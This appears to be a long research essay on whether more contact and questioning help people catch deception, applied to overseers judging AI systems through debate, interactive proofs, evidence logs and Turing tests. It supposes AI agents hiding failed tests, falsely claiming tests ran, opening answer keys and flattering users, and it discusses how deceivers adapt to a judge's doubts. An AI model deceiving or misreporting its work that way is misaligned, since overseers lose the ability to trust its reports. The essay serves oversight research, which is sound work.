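### Trust can grow faster than knowledge

In 1986 the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that closeness makes people worse at catching each other's lies. They argued that as two people grow closer, each becomes more confident of being able to read the other. This confidence strengthens their truth bias, the tendency to assume that the other person is being honest, so they miss more lies. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) describes a later study of romantic couples that supported the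 idea. People who were more confident that they could read their partner had a stronger truth bias and were less accurate.

People can become more confident in their judgements without becoming more accurate, even when nobody is lying. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to predict the other's answers to questionnaires on sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. On average, people were about 80% confident in their predictions. Those who felt more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, but not measurably more accurate on any of them. People in longer relationships were more confident only about sexual history, where they may also have been slightly more accurate, though the sample was too small to tell.

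Swann and Gill think that people mistake a rich picture of someone for an accurate one. Learning that a partner gives to charity and goes to church might make someone surer that the partner has had few lovers, even if neither fact is relevant. Similarly, a programmer who has worked with an AI assistant for months knows a great deal about its manner, strengths and usual mistakes, but little of that may indicate whether it would hide a failed test.

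Growing trust can lead a judge to catch fewer deceptive systems even while the judge's skill improves. The imaginary judge with a d′ of 1.1 and a lean towards "honest" of 0.3 catches 60% of deceptive systems and wrongly accuses 20% of honest ones. Suppose long contact raises d′ to 1.3 and the lean to 0.8. The judge now catches only 44% of deceptive systems and wrongly accuses about 7% of honest ones. If 5% of systems are deceptive, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would think the extra contact had helped.

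Some of the extra trust between friends is deserved. In *Deception and Its Detection Effects of Monetary Incentives and Personal Relationship History*, one player received money to share with another and could lie about the amount. Friends were more inclined than strangers to believe each other, but players also lied less often to friends. The players who heard these claims detected lies no better than chance. An AI system has no comparable reason to become more honest with someone who has used it for a long time.

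People can also lose trust quickly. McCornack and Levine studied 107 unmarried couples and found that, under certain conditions, people who were made suspicious became substantially better at detecting a partner's deception. This is more encouraging than Levine's general finding that suspicious people catch more lies but misjudge more truths, which offsets the gain. One possible reason is that partners already know things about each other that could expose a lie, but don't use them until something makes them doubt their partner.

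### Deceivers who adapt to the judge

Interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon developed in the 1990s, gives another reason why contact might favour the deceiver. In conversation, the deceiver can see how the judge reacts to the lie. A frown or a sceptical question reveals what the judge doubts, and the deceiver can then add a detail, change the subject or act more relaxed. Meanwhile, the judge has to listen, think of replies and keep the conversation going, so they have less attention left for checking what the deceiver says. Talking also builds rapport, and a friendly judge may fill gaps in the story with plausible explanations. The theory therefore predicts that deceivers start out somewhat awkward and become more convincing as they talk.

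*Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) tested this by comparing dialogue with monologue. Students spoke to a friend or a stranger about four personal topics, such as a recent mistake or their most unpleasant job. They told the truth on two topics and deceived their partner on the other two, in whatever way they liked. Half of the speakers had a two-way conversation, and the other half spoke without interruption. The partners then rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own.

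Partners judged deception less accurately in dialogue than in monologue, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077). The results did not support the prediction that judges would do worse as a deceptive dialogue went on. Averaged over dialogue and monologue, partners' ratings were off by 5.5 and 6.0 points when deception came in the first two topics, and by 4.6 and 4.9 points when it came in the last two. Burgoon and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the judges had improved. Speakers in dialogue mixed more truth into their deceptive answers, so there may have been less deception to miss. The researchers suggest a better test would control how much people lied and use longer conversations.

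Two other experiments compared people in a conversation with people who only watched it. In *Interpersonal deception: II*, 50 observers each watched video of two interviews in which the interviewee either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed more of what they heard than the observers did and were less accurate. Among judges who had not heard that anyone might be lying, the observers also relied on better cues than the interviewers did. In *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (2003), participants also judged speakers more leniently and less accurately than observers did. Both results fit Bond and DePaulo's broader finding that people tend to regard those they interact with as honest.

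The Turing test transcripts suggest the opposite, since the interrogators did better than people who read the transcripts later. The results may differ because the participants had different goals. Turing interrogators only had to find the machine, and they could choose questions for that purpose. The partners in the dialogue experiment didn't know about the lying, and the researchers had told them that their main goal was to keep the conversation flowing smoothly. Conversation probably helps people judge when they can use it to test the other party, but hurts when they have to keep it pleasant. Most people who use a chatbot at work are more like the dialogue partners, because they are trying to get something done.

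Deceivers can notice doubt. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, in *Interpersonal Deception*, made some interviewers suspicious before they questioned friends or strangers, and found that people perceived the suspicion. A language model can't see a frown, but a sceptical question becomes part of the text from which it produces its next reply. A model that flatters its user could also build rapport. But an overseer can often open a fresh session in which the model has no record of the earlier questions, whereas a human deceiver would usually remember them. The overseer can still use what they learnt from the earlier session.

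### Weeks of lies in a board game

All of these conversations were short. Contact lasts longer in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often betray them. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues collected about 17,000 messages from twelve online games that lasted for weeks. The sender of each message marked whether it was a lie, and the recipient marked whether they thought it was one. Players lied without being told to, and everyone knew that others might lie.

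Even so, the players missed most lies. Peskov and colleagues measured their performance with F1, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of accusations that were correct. The players scored 22.5 out of 100. If they had made exactly as many accusations as there were lies, this score would mean that they caught fewer than one lie in four and that more than three in four accusations were wrong. Someone who picked the same number of messages at random would have caught fewer than one lie in ten, so the players had some ability to tell lies from truths.

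The score is low partly because only about 5% of the messages were lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which reuses the data, reports that deceptive moves, the kind of lie most relevant to its work on negotiation, made up under 1.7% of all messages. In a batch with 5% liars, the imaginary judge with a d′ of 1.1 would catch 60% of them but score only about 22, because most of the judge's accusations would be false.

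The Diplomacy data show that long contact and a strong reason for suspicion are not enough to expose most lies when nearly every message is honest. An overseer is in much the same position with an AI system that behaves well nearly all the time. But without a comparison group of players who had only just met, we can't conclude that weeks of contact made the players worse at spotting lies.

### Attention fades

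Watching for a rare event is also tiring. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. About one step in 150 was twice the usual length, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. People who rested for half an hour after each half-hour of watching did not show it.

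People who watch for a long time usually make fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer signals, which suggests that some of the decline comes from a growing reluctance to report anything. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence of this reluctance, but also of a reduced ability to tell signals from noise and of moments when people stopped paying attention altogether.

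People miss rare targets more often, even without hours of watching. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that most of the effect came from a greater tendency to answer "nothing there", while people's ability to tell whether a target was present changed little.

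Both effects make extra turns less useful, but those turns still help a judge catch more incidents in total, provided that the judge reports each one on seeing it. If a system misbehaves on 1% of turns, a judge who recognises 93% of incidents needs 321 turns for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If rarity cuts recognition to 70%, as it did in the luggage task, the judge needs 427 turns. Fading attention does more damage when the important evidence comes late. If a system starts to misbehave only after fifty turns, the judge will already be tired, and a reviewer who reads twenty transcripts in one sitting will give the last few the least attention.

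Reliable machines can also make people less watchful. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), reviews research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to check an automated system less than its failures warrant. In a 1993 experiment it discusses, people in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Complacency appeared after about twenty minutes.

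People caught nearly all of the failures when they had nothing else to do, so a long stretch of automated work makes people complacent only when something else competes for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't remove it. This suggests that people who run AI agents in the background while they do other work are at risk of complacency, and may come to approve the agents' requests out of habit.

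Long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI, so some other change between the periods may have caused the drop. Finding growths is also different from catching a system that misleads its users. Still, a reviewer who can no longer do the work unaided is less likely to notice when an AI has deliberately done it badly.

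### When familiarity helps

The obvious objection is that knowing someone should make their lies easier to spot, because a lie may stand out against their normal behaviour. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* found only a small advantage in its pooled results, but just 20 of its 384 groups of judges had any earlier exposure to the speaker. Other studies have found that close relationships help. Comadena's dissertation, *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, found that intimates were generally better than friends at detecting deception about both facts and feelings, the opposite of what McCornack and Parks would predict.

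Morris and colleagues followed 45 pairs of new friends to find out where such an advantage comes from. One friend in each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips, sometimes showing real feelings and sometimes faking the opposite. The other friend then watched silent footage of that person's face and a stranger's, and judged which reactions were real. The pairs did this one month into the friendship and again at six months. Overall, judges were right 61% of the time about friends and 48% about strangers.

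Among the pairs who felt close, accuracy about friends rose from 56% to 66%, although the statistical evidence for this rise was weak. When the judges watched the original footage again at six months, they were still right only 56% of the time. It seems that their friends' faces had become easier to read, because judges who had learnt to read their friends should have done better on the old footage too. Accuracy about strangers fell from 50% to 38% over the same period, which accounts for more than half of the growth in the gap between friends and strangers. Pairs who were less close did not improve.

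These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn an AI system's tells through exposure alone. Friends may let their guard down with each other, but a deceptive system has no obvious reason to. The study concerns faces, which a text conversation doesn't have. Friends also lost their advantage over strangers when the person on the screen was faking, especially when that person was hiding an unpleasant feeling. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may avoid noticing what a friend wants to keep private. They also cite a diary study of everyday lies that linked the discovery of a lie to emotional closeness, but not to the length of the relationship or the frequency of contact.

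A brief acquaintance with a speaker may help people detect deception as much as a longer one does. *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, by Cash, Spenard and Russell, compared judgements of people the judges already knew, people they had got to know during the experiment, and strangers. Judges were more accurate about people they already knew than about strangers, but no more accurate than about people they had just got to know. They still believed they were best at judging the people they had known beforehand. Judges were also more likely to believe statements that the speaker had practised, whether or not they were true. The same bias may affect judgements of language models, which rarely hesitate or stumble.

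Familiarity therefore helps most when the judge can compare a new statement with confirmed examples of honest behaviour from the same system on similar topics. A long history alone may not provide such examples. The comparison also fails when a developer replaces the model behind a familiar name, because the new model may behave differently while the user trusts it as before. Familiarity is most likely to do harm when the judge has a reason to want the partner to be honest. Friends and lovers have such a reason, and so does a manager whose project depends on an AI agent's work.

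## The case that questioning and outside evidence matter more than time

A judge can spend hours with a system and still have only the system's own statements as evidence. On this view, detection depends on whether the judge obtains evidence that a deceiver cannot control, such as a record that someone else keeps. Extra time helps little unless the judge uses it to get such evidence.

### How people discover lies in everyday life

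In 2002 the communication researchers Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and how they had found out. Most had learnt the truth from a third party, from physical evidence or from a confession, often long after the lie. They had seldom worked it out from the liar's manner.

In discussing the study, Sanchez points out that people in everyday life can look for tangible evidence, ask others and learn what the liar stood to gain. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis could do none of this, so their 54% accuracy may reflect the limited information they had as much as their skill at judging it.

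Time still matters in these stories, since a receipt or a talkative friend may take weeks to turn up, but no further contact with the liar is needed in the meantime. If an AI assistant falsely reports that it ran a set of tests, its user may find out a month later from the server's records. Talking with the assistant during that month would not have helped the user find out sooner.

The students could only describe lies they had discovered. Lies that leave no records may mostly stay hidden, so we can't use the study to estimate the share of all lies that outside evidence exposes. People may also forget the strange remark that made them start looking for evidence.

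### Truth-default theory and the right question

Levine summarises his *truth-default theory* in *Deception and Deception Detection*. The theory starts from the idea that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them doubt it. This usually works well because most people are honest most of the time. People start to doubt when they notice a motive to lie or a conflict with something they know, or when someone else warns them. Doubt alone doesn't reveal the truth, but it leads people to look for evidence or press for a confession. A single remark from a colleague can prompt doubt at once, so it can help more than an extra hour with a plausible speaker who gives no cause for doubt.

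Levine and colleagues tested expert questioning by having students play a quiz with a partner who was secretly a research assistant. Some pairs cheated. The Psychologist reports that 136 other students who watched recordings of experts interviewing the players identified the cheats with 92.7% accuracy. In a follow-up, five US federal agents questioned 89 players in their own styles for 3 to 18 minutes. Cheating occurred in 40 of the 89 cases. The agents obtained confessions in 34 of those 40, and no innocent player confessed.

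Most of the agents' success came from getting cheats to confess, rather than from reading their behaviour. Anyone who called the confessed cheats guilty and everyone else honest would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93%. An AI system's confession is weaker evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may admit to something it didn't do.

The choice of questions can also affect accuracy when no one confesses. *Diagnostic Utility* (Blair, Clare and Levine, 2013) reports six studies using questions written to be more or less useful for telling honest people from liars. Good questions raised accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges, while subtly different ones lowered it below chance. Levine (2023) repeated the comparison with 81 South Korean students who watched interviews in English, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the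 questions.

Accuracy below chance means that the answers made honest people look guilty. For example, an innocent player whose partner suggested cheating might hesitate when an interviewer asks whether anything unusual happened, while a cheat has a denial ready. More questions of this kind would lower accuracy further. If an unbiased judge is right 30% of the time, the square-root rule predicts that four times as many independent questions of the same quality would reduce accuracy to about 15%. Levine told Medical Xpress (2014) that fairly minor changes to the questions can greatly improve accuracy, even in brief interviews.

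Some changes in questioning matter less. In another cheating experiment, interviewers accused some of the 104 players, questioned others neutrally, and tried bait questions or false evidence on the rest. The 157 people who watched the interviews were about equally accurate whichever style they saw. Their overall accuracy was 72%, but it fell to 62% when the researchers left out confessions and adjusted for the proportion of cheaters. False evidence did raise the confession rate, to 80% from 20% under neutral questioning.

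### Withholding what the judge already knows

A judge who already has some evidence must decide when to reveal it. In the *Strategic Use of Evidence* (SUE), a police interviewing technique, the interviewer withholds the evidence until the suspect has given an account. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, explains that the technique assumes that liars and truth-tellers think differently during an interview and that both try to control how they come across. An innocent person usually does this by telling the whole story. A guilty person has to decide what to admit, and tends to leave out or deny incriminating facts that the interviewer doesn't seem to know.

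Suppose someone steals a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police find a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. The interviewer first asks the suspect to describe the visit in their own words, without mentioning the fingerprints. The interviewer then asks about the relevant part of the shop, such as whether the suspect noticed a briefcase or moved anything. These questions give an innocent suspect a chance to mention touching the briefcase, and they rule out excuses that a thief might invent later. The interviewer reveals the fingerprints and asks for an explanation only after these questions.

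A thief who denies touching the briefcase before hearing about the fingerprints on it has contradicted evidence that can't be explained away. If the interviewer had mentioned the fingerprints at the start, the thief could have claimed to have moved the briefcase to reach a shelf.

*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) tested the technique with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Of the trainees who had learnt the technique, 85.4% correctly judged whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56.1% of those who hadn't. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer had learnt the technique. The lower accuracy of the other group suggests that having evidence is not enough if the interviewer uses it badly.

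The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size, those percentages correspond to 35 and 23 correct verdicts out of 41, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points. The technique also needs true, relevant evidence that the suspect doesn't expect the interviewer to have. A suspect who guesses what the police know can admit the harmless parts and lie only about the rest.

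The same logic applies to an AI agent whose overseer has a log of the files it opened. The overseer can ask the agent to describe its work before mentioning the log. If the agent says it never opened the answer key and the log shows that it did, the account is false, however fluent it is, but the agent may have made an honest mistake. The overseer loses much of the advantage if the agent can edit the log or knows exactly what the log records.

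### Questions the liar has not prepared for

Interviewers without such evidence can try to create it. *Translating theory into practice* describes *cognitive lie detection*, which, like SUE, aims to amplify faint differences between liars and truth-tellers. One method is to ask *unanticipated questions*. Two suspects who claim to have had lunch together will probably have agreed on the restaurant and the food. An interviewer can question them separately and ask who sat nearest the door, or have each draw the table. People who really had lunch there can answer from memory, while liars have to invent answers and hope they match.

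The earlier study of repeated interviews, with 475 students and 142 police officers as judges, relied on a similar idea. Liars normally repeat the same story in each interview, so their consistency reveals little. Inconsistency and evasive answers distinguished liars from truth-tellers only when the researchers used interviews that made this strategy difficult, so a second interview alone would not have been enough.

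Small studies and selective publication may have exaggerated these effects, as with other cues to lying. Honest people also misremember details such as where they sat. A question surprises a liar only once, and people who know the method can prepare more thoroughly.

Language models pose a further difficulty because they can invent a seating plan as quickly as a menu. An overseer could ask two separate copies of a model the same unexpected question and compare their answers, but the copies may invent the same detail because they have the same training. Asking for something the overseer can check against another source avoids this problem.

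### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have worked out when questioning can protect a weak judge from a much more capable deceiver. In an *interactive proof*, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines formally, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a mathematical statement is true, and may lie in any way.

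In a standard example, the prover claims that two graphs (networks of dots joined by lines) are not *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling the dots in one cannot produce the other. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either original, so any prover can only guess and has a 50% chance of getting caught. After ten rounds with fresh coin flips and shuffles, a lying prover's chance of going uncaught is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

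The verifier does not need to understand how the prover tells the graphs apart. Its only protection against a cheating prover is to make a new random choice each round and keep the choice secret. If the prover could see or predict those choices, even a thousand correct answers would not be evidence that it can tell the graphs apart.

The verifier could also send ten separately shuffled graphs at once, instead of one after another, and get the same protection. *How to Avoid Debate* uses this kind of parallel repetition in a more general proof system, where σ copies reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−σ. Both sides do σ times as much work, but the number of rounds stays the same.

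Other proofs do need successive rounds. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables, which is more than a billion values. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial that describes how the total depends on one variable. The verifier checks that it agrees with the previous claim, then replaces that variable with a random number. The prover must now defend a claim with one fewer variable. After 30 rounds, one value is left, which the verifier can calculate alone.

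A prover who starts with a false total has to support it with a false polynomial. Two different short polynomials agree at only a few points, so the random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. This works only if the prover commits to each polynomial before learning the number, much as a suspect in a SUE interview commits to a story before hearing the evidence.

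In 1990 Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that, with enough rounds, an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no short written proof that the verifier could read instead. More rounds therefore allow a weak verifier to check claims it otherwise could not, as well as reducing the chance of error.

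### When the verifier is a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who checks a language model's claim through a series of questions and may make mistakes in checking. An answer counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing the check, whatever the language model said. Questions that only ask for clarification can help the person decide what to check next, but they add no evidence.

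One of their examples is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, picks one at random and compares it with fixed records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each check has a 1% chance of finding the problem, so it takes 299 independent checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking all 100 would be quicker. Random checks save effort only when a false claim has to fail many of the possible checks.

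Some mathematical tests have this property. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can apply both the original tables and the claimed answer to the same random list of numbers and see whether the results match. A wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 50%. Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with doing the whole multiplication again, for a person with a fixed amount of effort to spend:

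| | Risk of accepting a false answer | Chance of accepting a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | at most 5% | at least 90% |
| Five random tests | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |
| Full multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |

Only the five tests were guaranteed to meet both targets, even though the full multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes. However, these figures depend on how hard each task is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

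Their model also shows that a review can be too long. Each check gives the person another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. In another of their examples, the person becomes slightly less reliable with every check. Reviews of 2 to 11 checks are guaranteed to accept no more than 10% of false claims and reject no more than 20% of true ones. Beyond 11 checks, the guarantee for true claims no longer holds.

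Ordinary conversation with a chatbot lacks the features that make these guarantees possible. The chance that a typical question will expose a lie is unknown, and a plausible answer can steer the person away from the weak point. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing follow-up questions with random checks that the model's answers can't influence. Their guarantees also apply only to claims with a definite truth value, such as "this schedule has no conflicts." It is much harder to turn "this system has no hidden aims" into a list of checkable requirements. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that errors fall exponentially with more rounds only if the verifier can confirm valid answers and spot errors before becoming too tired.

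Resetting an AI system can also help the verifier. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes proofs in which the verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state, asks a question, then restores the snapshot and asks a different one. The prover therefore can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method requires control of the machine running the model, and so far it has been tested only in a preliminary experiment on images of handwritten digits.

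### Debate and consultancy

An opponent can also provide evidence that a deceiver can't control. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time.

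In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, had read the stories and could reveal short verified quotations. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with GPT-4-Turbo.

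More recent experiments used topics on which judges might already hold mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

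| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, sceptical judges | 69% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% |

The results mostly favour debate, but the last two rows are weak evidence. The difference among the COVID-19 sceptics was not statistically significant. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose significantly from 41% in the debate group but did not improve in the consultancy group. However, the groups were small enough that chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Some of the debate group's rise may have come from people who guessed both times, were unlucky at first, and then scored closer to 50%.

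Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes similar criticism. The setting is still relevant to deception because the judge faces an adviser who may be trying to mislead.

An opponent can bring out crucial evidence that a judge fails to get from a dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues found that this failure occurred in 52% of judges' wrong verdicts in consultancy with human advisers. Khan and colleagues found it in 74% of such mistakes. If an adviser produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. An opponent has a reason to find that evidence, even if the judge doesn't know what to ask for.

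Verified quotations also helped judges. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only arguments, language models acting as judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only quotations, the judges were much more accurate than when they saw arguments and quotations together. Arguments gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead, because only quotations had to come from the story. These judges were not people, but the result supports the view that evidence outside a deceiver's control matters more than additional conversation.

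### What extra rounds of debate added

The earliest experiments gave little reason to think that more rounds would help. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alicia Parrish's team tested one-turn and then two-turn debates in 2022, with human debaters and judges, and neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could end a session when they liked, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, while consultancies with human advisers averaged 4.0 and were less accurate. Judges gained about nine times as much information per round from debate as from consultancy. But in a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least two rounds. That sounds sensible, although a quarter of the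 mistakes is only about six debates, and we would need to know how often judges who stopped that early were right.

Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds and tested whether judges benefited from asking questions. Human judges who asked questions during a debate were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished one. In a survey during the project, 44% of the judges who responded said more than three rounds would be useful.

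The researchers didn't test that with people, but they ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds with language models as judges. In debate, these judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate. But in consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest advisers became less persuasive, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the adviser. This is evidence that longer questioning can help when there is no opponent, though it may not apply to people.

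Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect across a wider range of tasks, again with language models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a single criticism of a proposed solution provided nearly all the benefit of debate on coding and logic problems, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion to summarise, and checked less of the solution than they had without it.

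*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from extra rounds. The researchers trained models through debate, with another model as judge. When they weakened the judge, training worked better with an answer and a criticism than with an answer alone, and better still when the first debater could reply. Training with the weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same final accuracy as training with a standard judge and no reply. But a weak judge doesn't always benefit from extra rounds, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline over longer debates shows. The two experiments differ in many ways, including whether the debaters had any training in debate. Extra rounds probably help a weak judge only if they bring corrections that the judge can recognise.

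Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns, so we can't tell from their results whether more turns would have helped. They did test another use of extra time by having some judges discuss a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading it. These judges' accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. When the researchers instead combined judges' separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy was 65%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, pooling up to six judges' verdicts in a similar way raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Several people who each spend a short time on a case may therefore judge it better than one person who spends much longer, if they reach their verdicts separately.

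## Turing tests of different lengths

Turing tests are useful for studying the effect of interaction time, because researchers always know the right answer and, in most of the tests below, a judge's general tendency to guess "human" or "machine" doesn't affect the score. But the results seem to conflict. In one study, interrogators who questioned recent models for fifteen minutes did no better than chance. In another, interrogators could talk for as long as they liked, and 36 out of 37 identified the machine.

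### Turing's five minutes

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Some organisers have since treated these figures as rules. The University of Reading relied on them in 2014 when it announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues object in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) that Turing was making a forecast and never set a time limit. In the game he described, questioning ends when the interrogator reaches a decision. The machine succeeds if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify a man pretending to be a woman in the same kind of game.

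Temtsin and colleagues are probably right about what Turing meant. Jones and Bergen agree that he was vague about how to run the test, and they point out that five minutes has become the convention. We can't tell from either view whether judges would do better with more time.

Early contests don't help much with that question either. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, ran from 1991 to 2019 and changed its format several times. Rahimov and colleagues mention complaints that its untrained judges had to decide quickly. They also describe *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or an AI. Players who had talked to an AI recognised it 62% of the time, but all the chats had the same time limit, so this result doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

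### From five minutes to fifteen

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute games with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played some games with the instructions to act like a slang-using young person (the "persona") and others with only a brief instruction to seem human. GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA served as weaker opponents.

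Jones and Bergen preregistered the fifteen-minute study and recruited 205 people from Prolific, who completed 396 games. Interrogators could no longer stop early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. A typical conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each machine for the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes, undergraduates | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
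|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 16.8% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. By that standard, GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed after fifteen minutes. With either machine, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain the results of the shorter games.

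That conclusion is sound, but a machine can pass a longer test even if the extra time helps interrogators. Comparing the same machine at both lengths is a better way to look for an effect of time. This comparison is possible only for ELIZA and for LLaMa with the persona, and only among people from Prolific. LLaMa's win rate fell from 64.7% (90 of 139 games) to 55.6% (84 of 151), and ELIZA's fell from 27.4% (20 of 73) to 16.8% (16 of 95), according to a calculation from Jones and Bergen's published tables.

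Neither drop is statistically significant alone. Each has a z-score of about 1.6, so if time made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. For LLaMa, the data are consistent with anything from a two-point rise to a twenty-point fall. The two drops together are stronger evidence, with a combined z-score of about 2.3, but that figure is too high because it treats every verdict as independent when each interrogator gave several.

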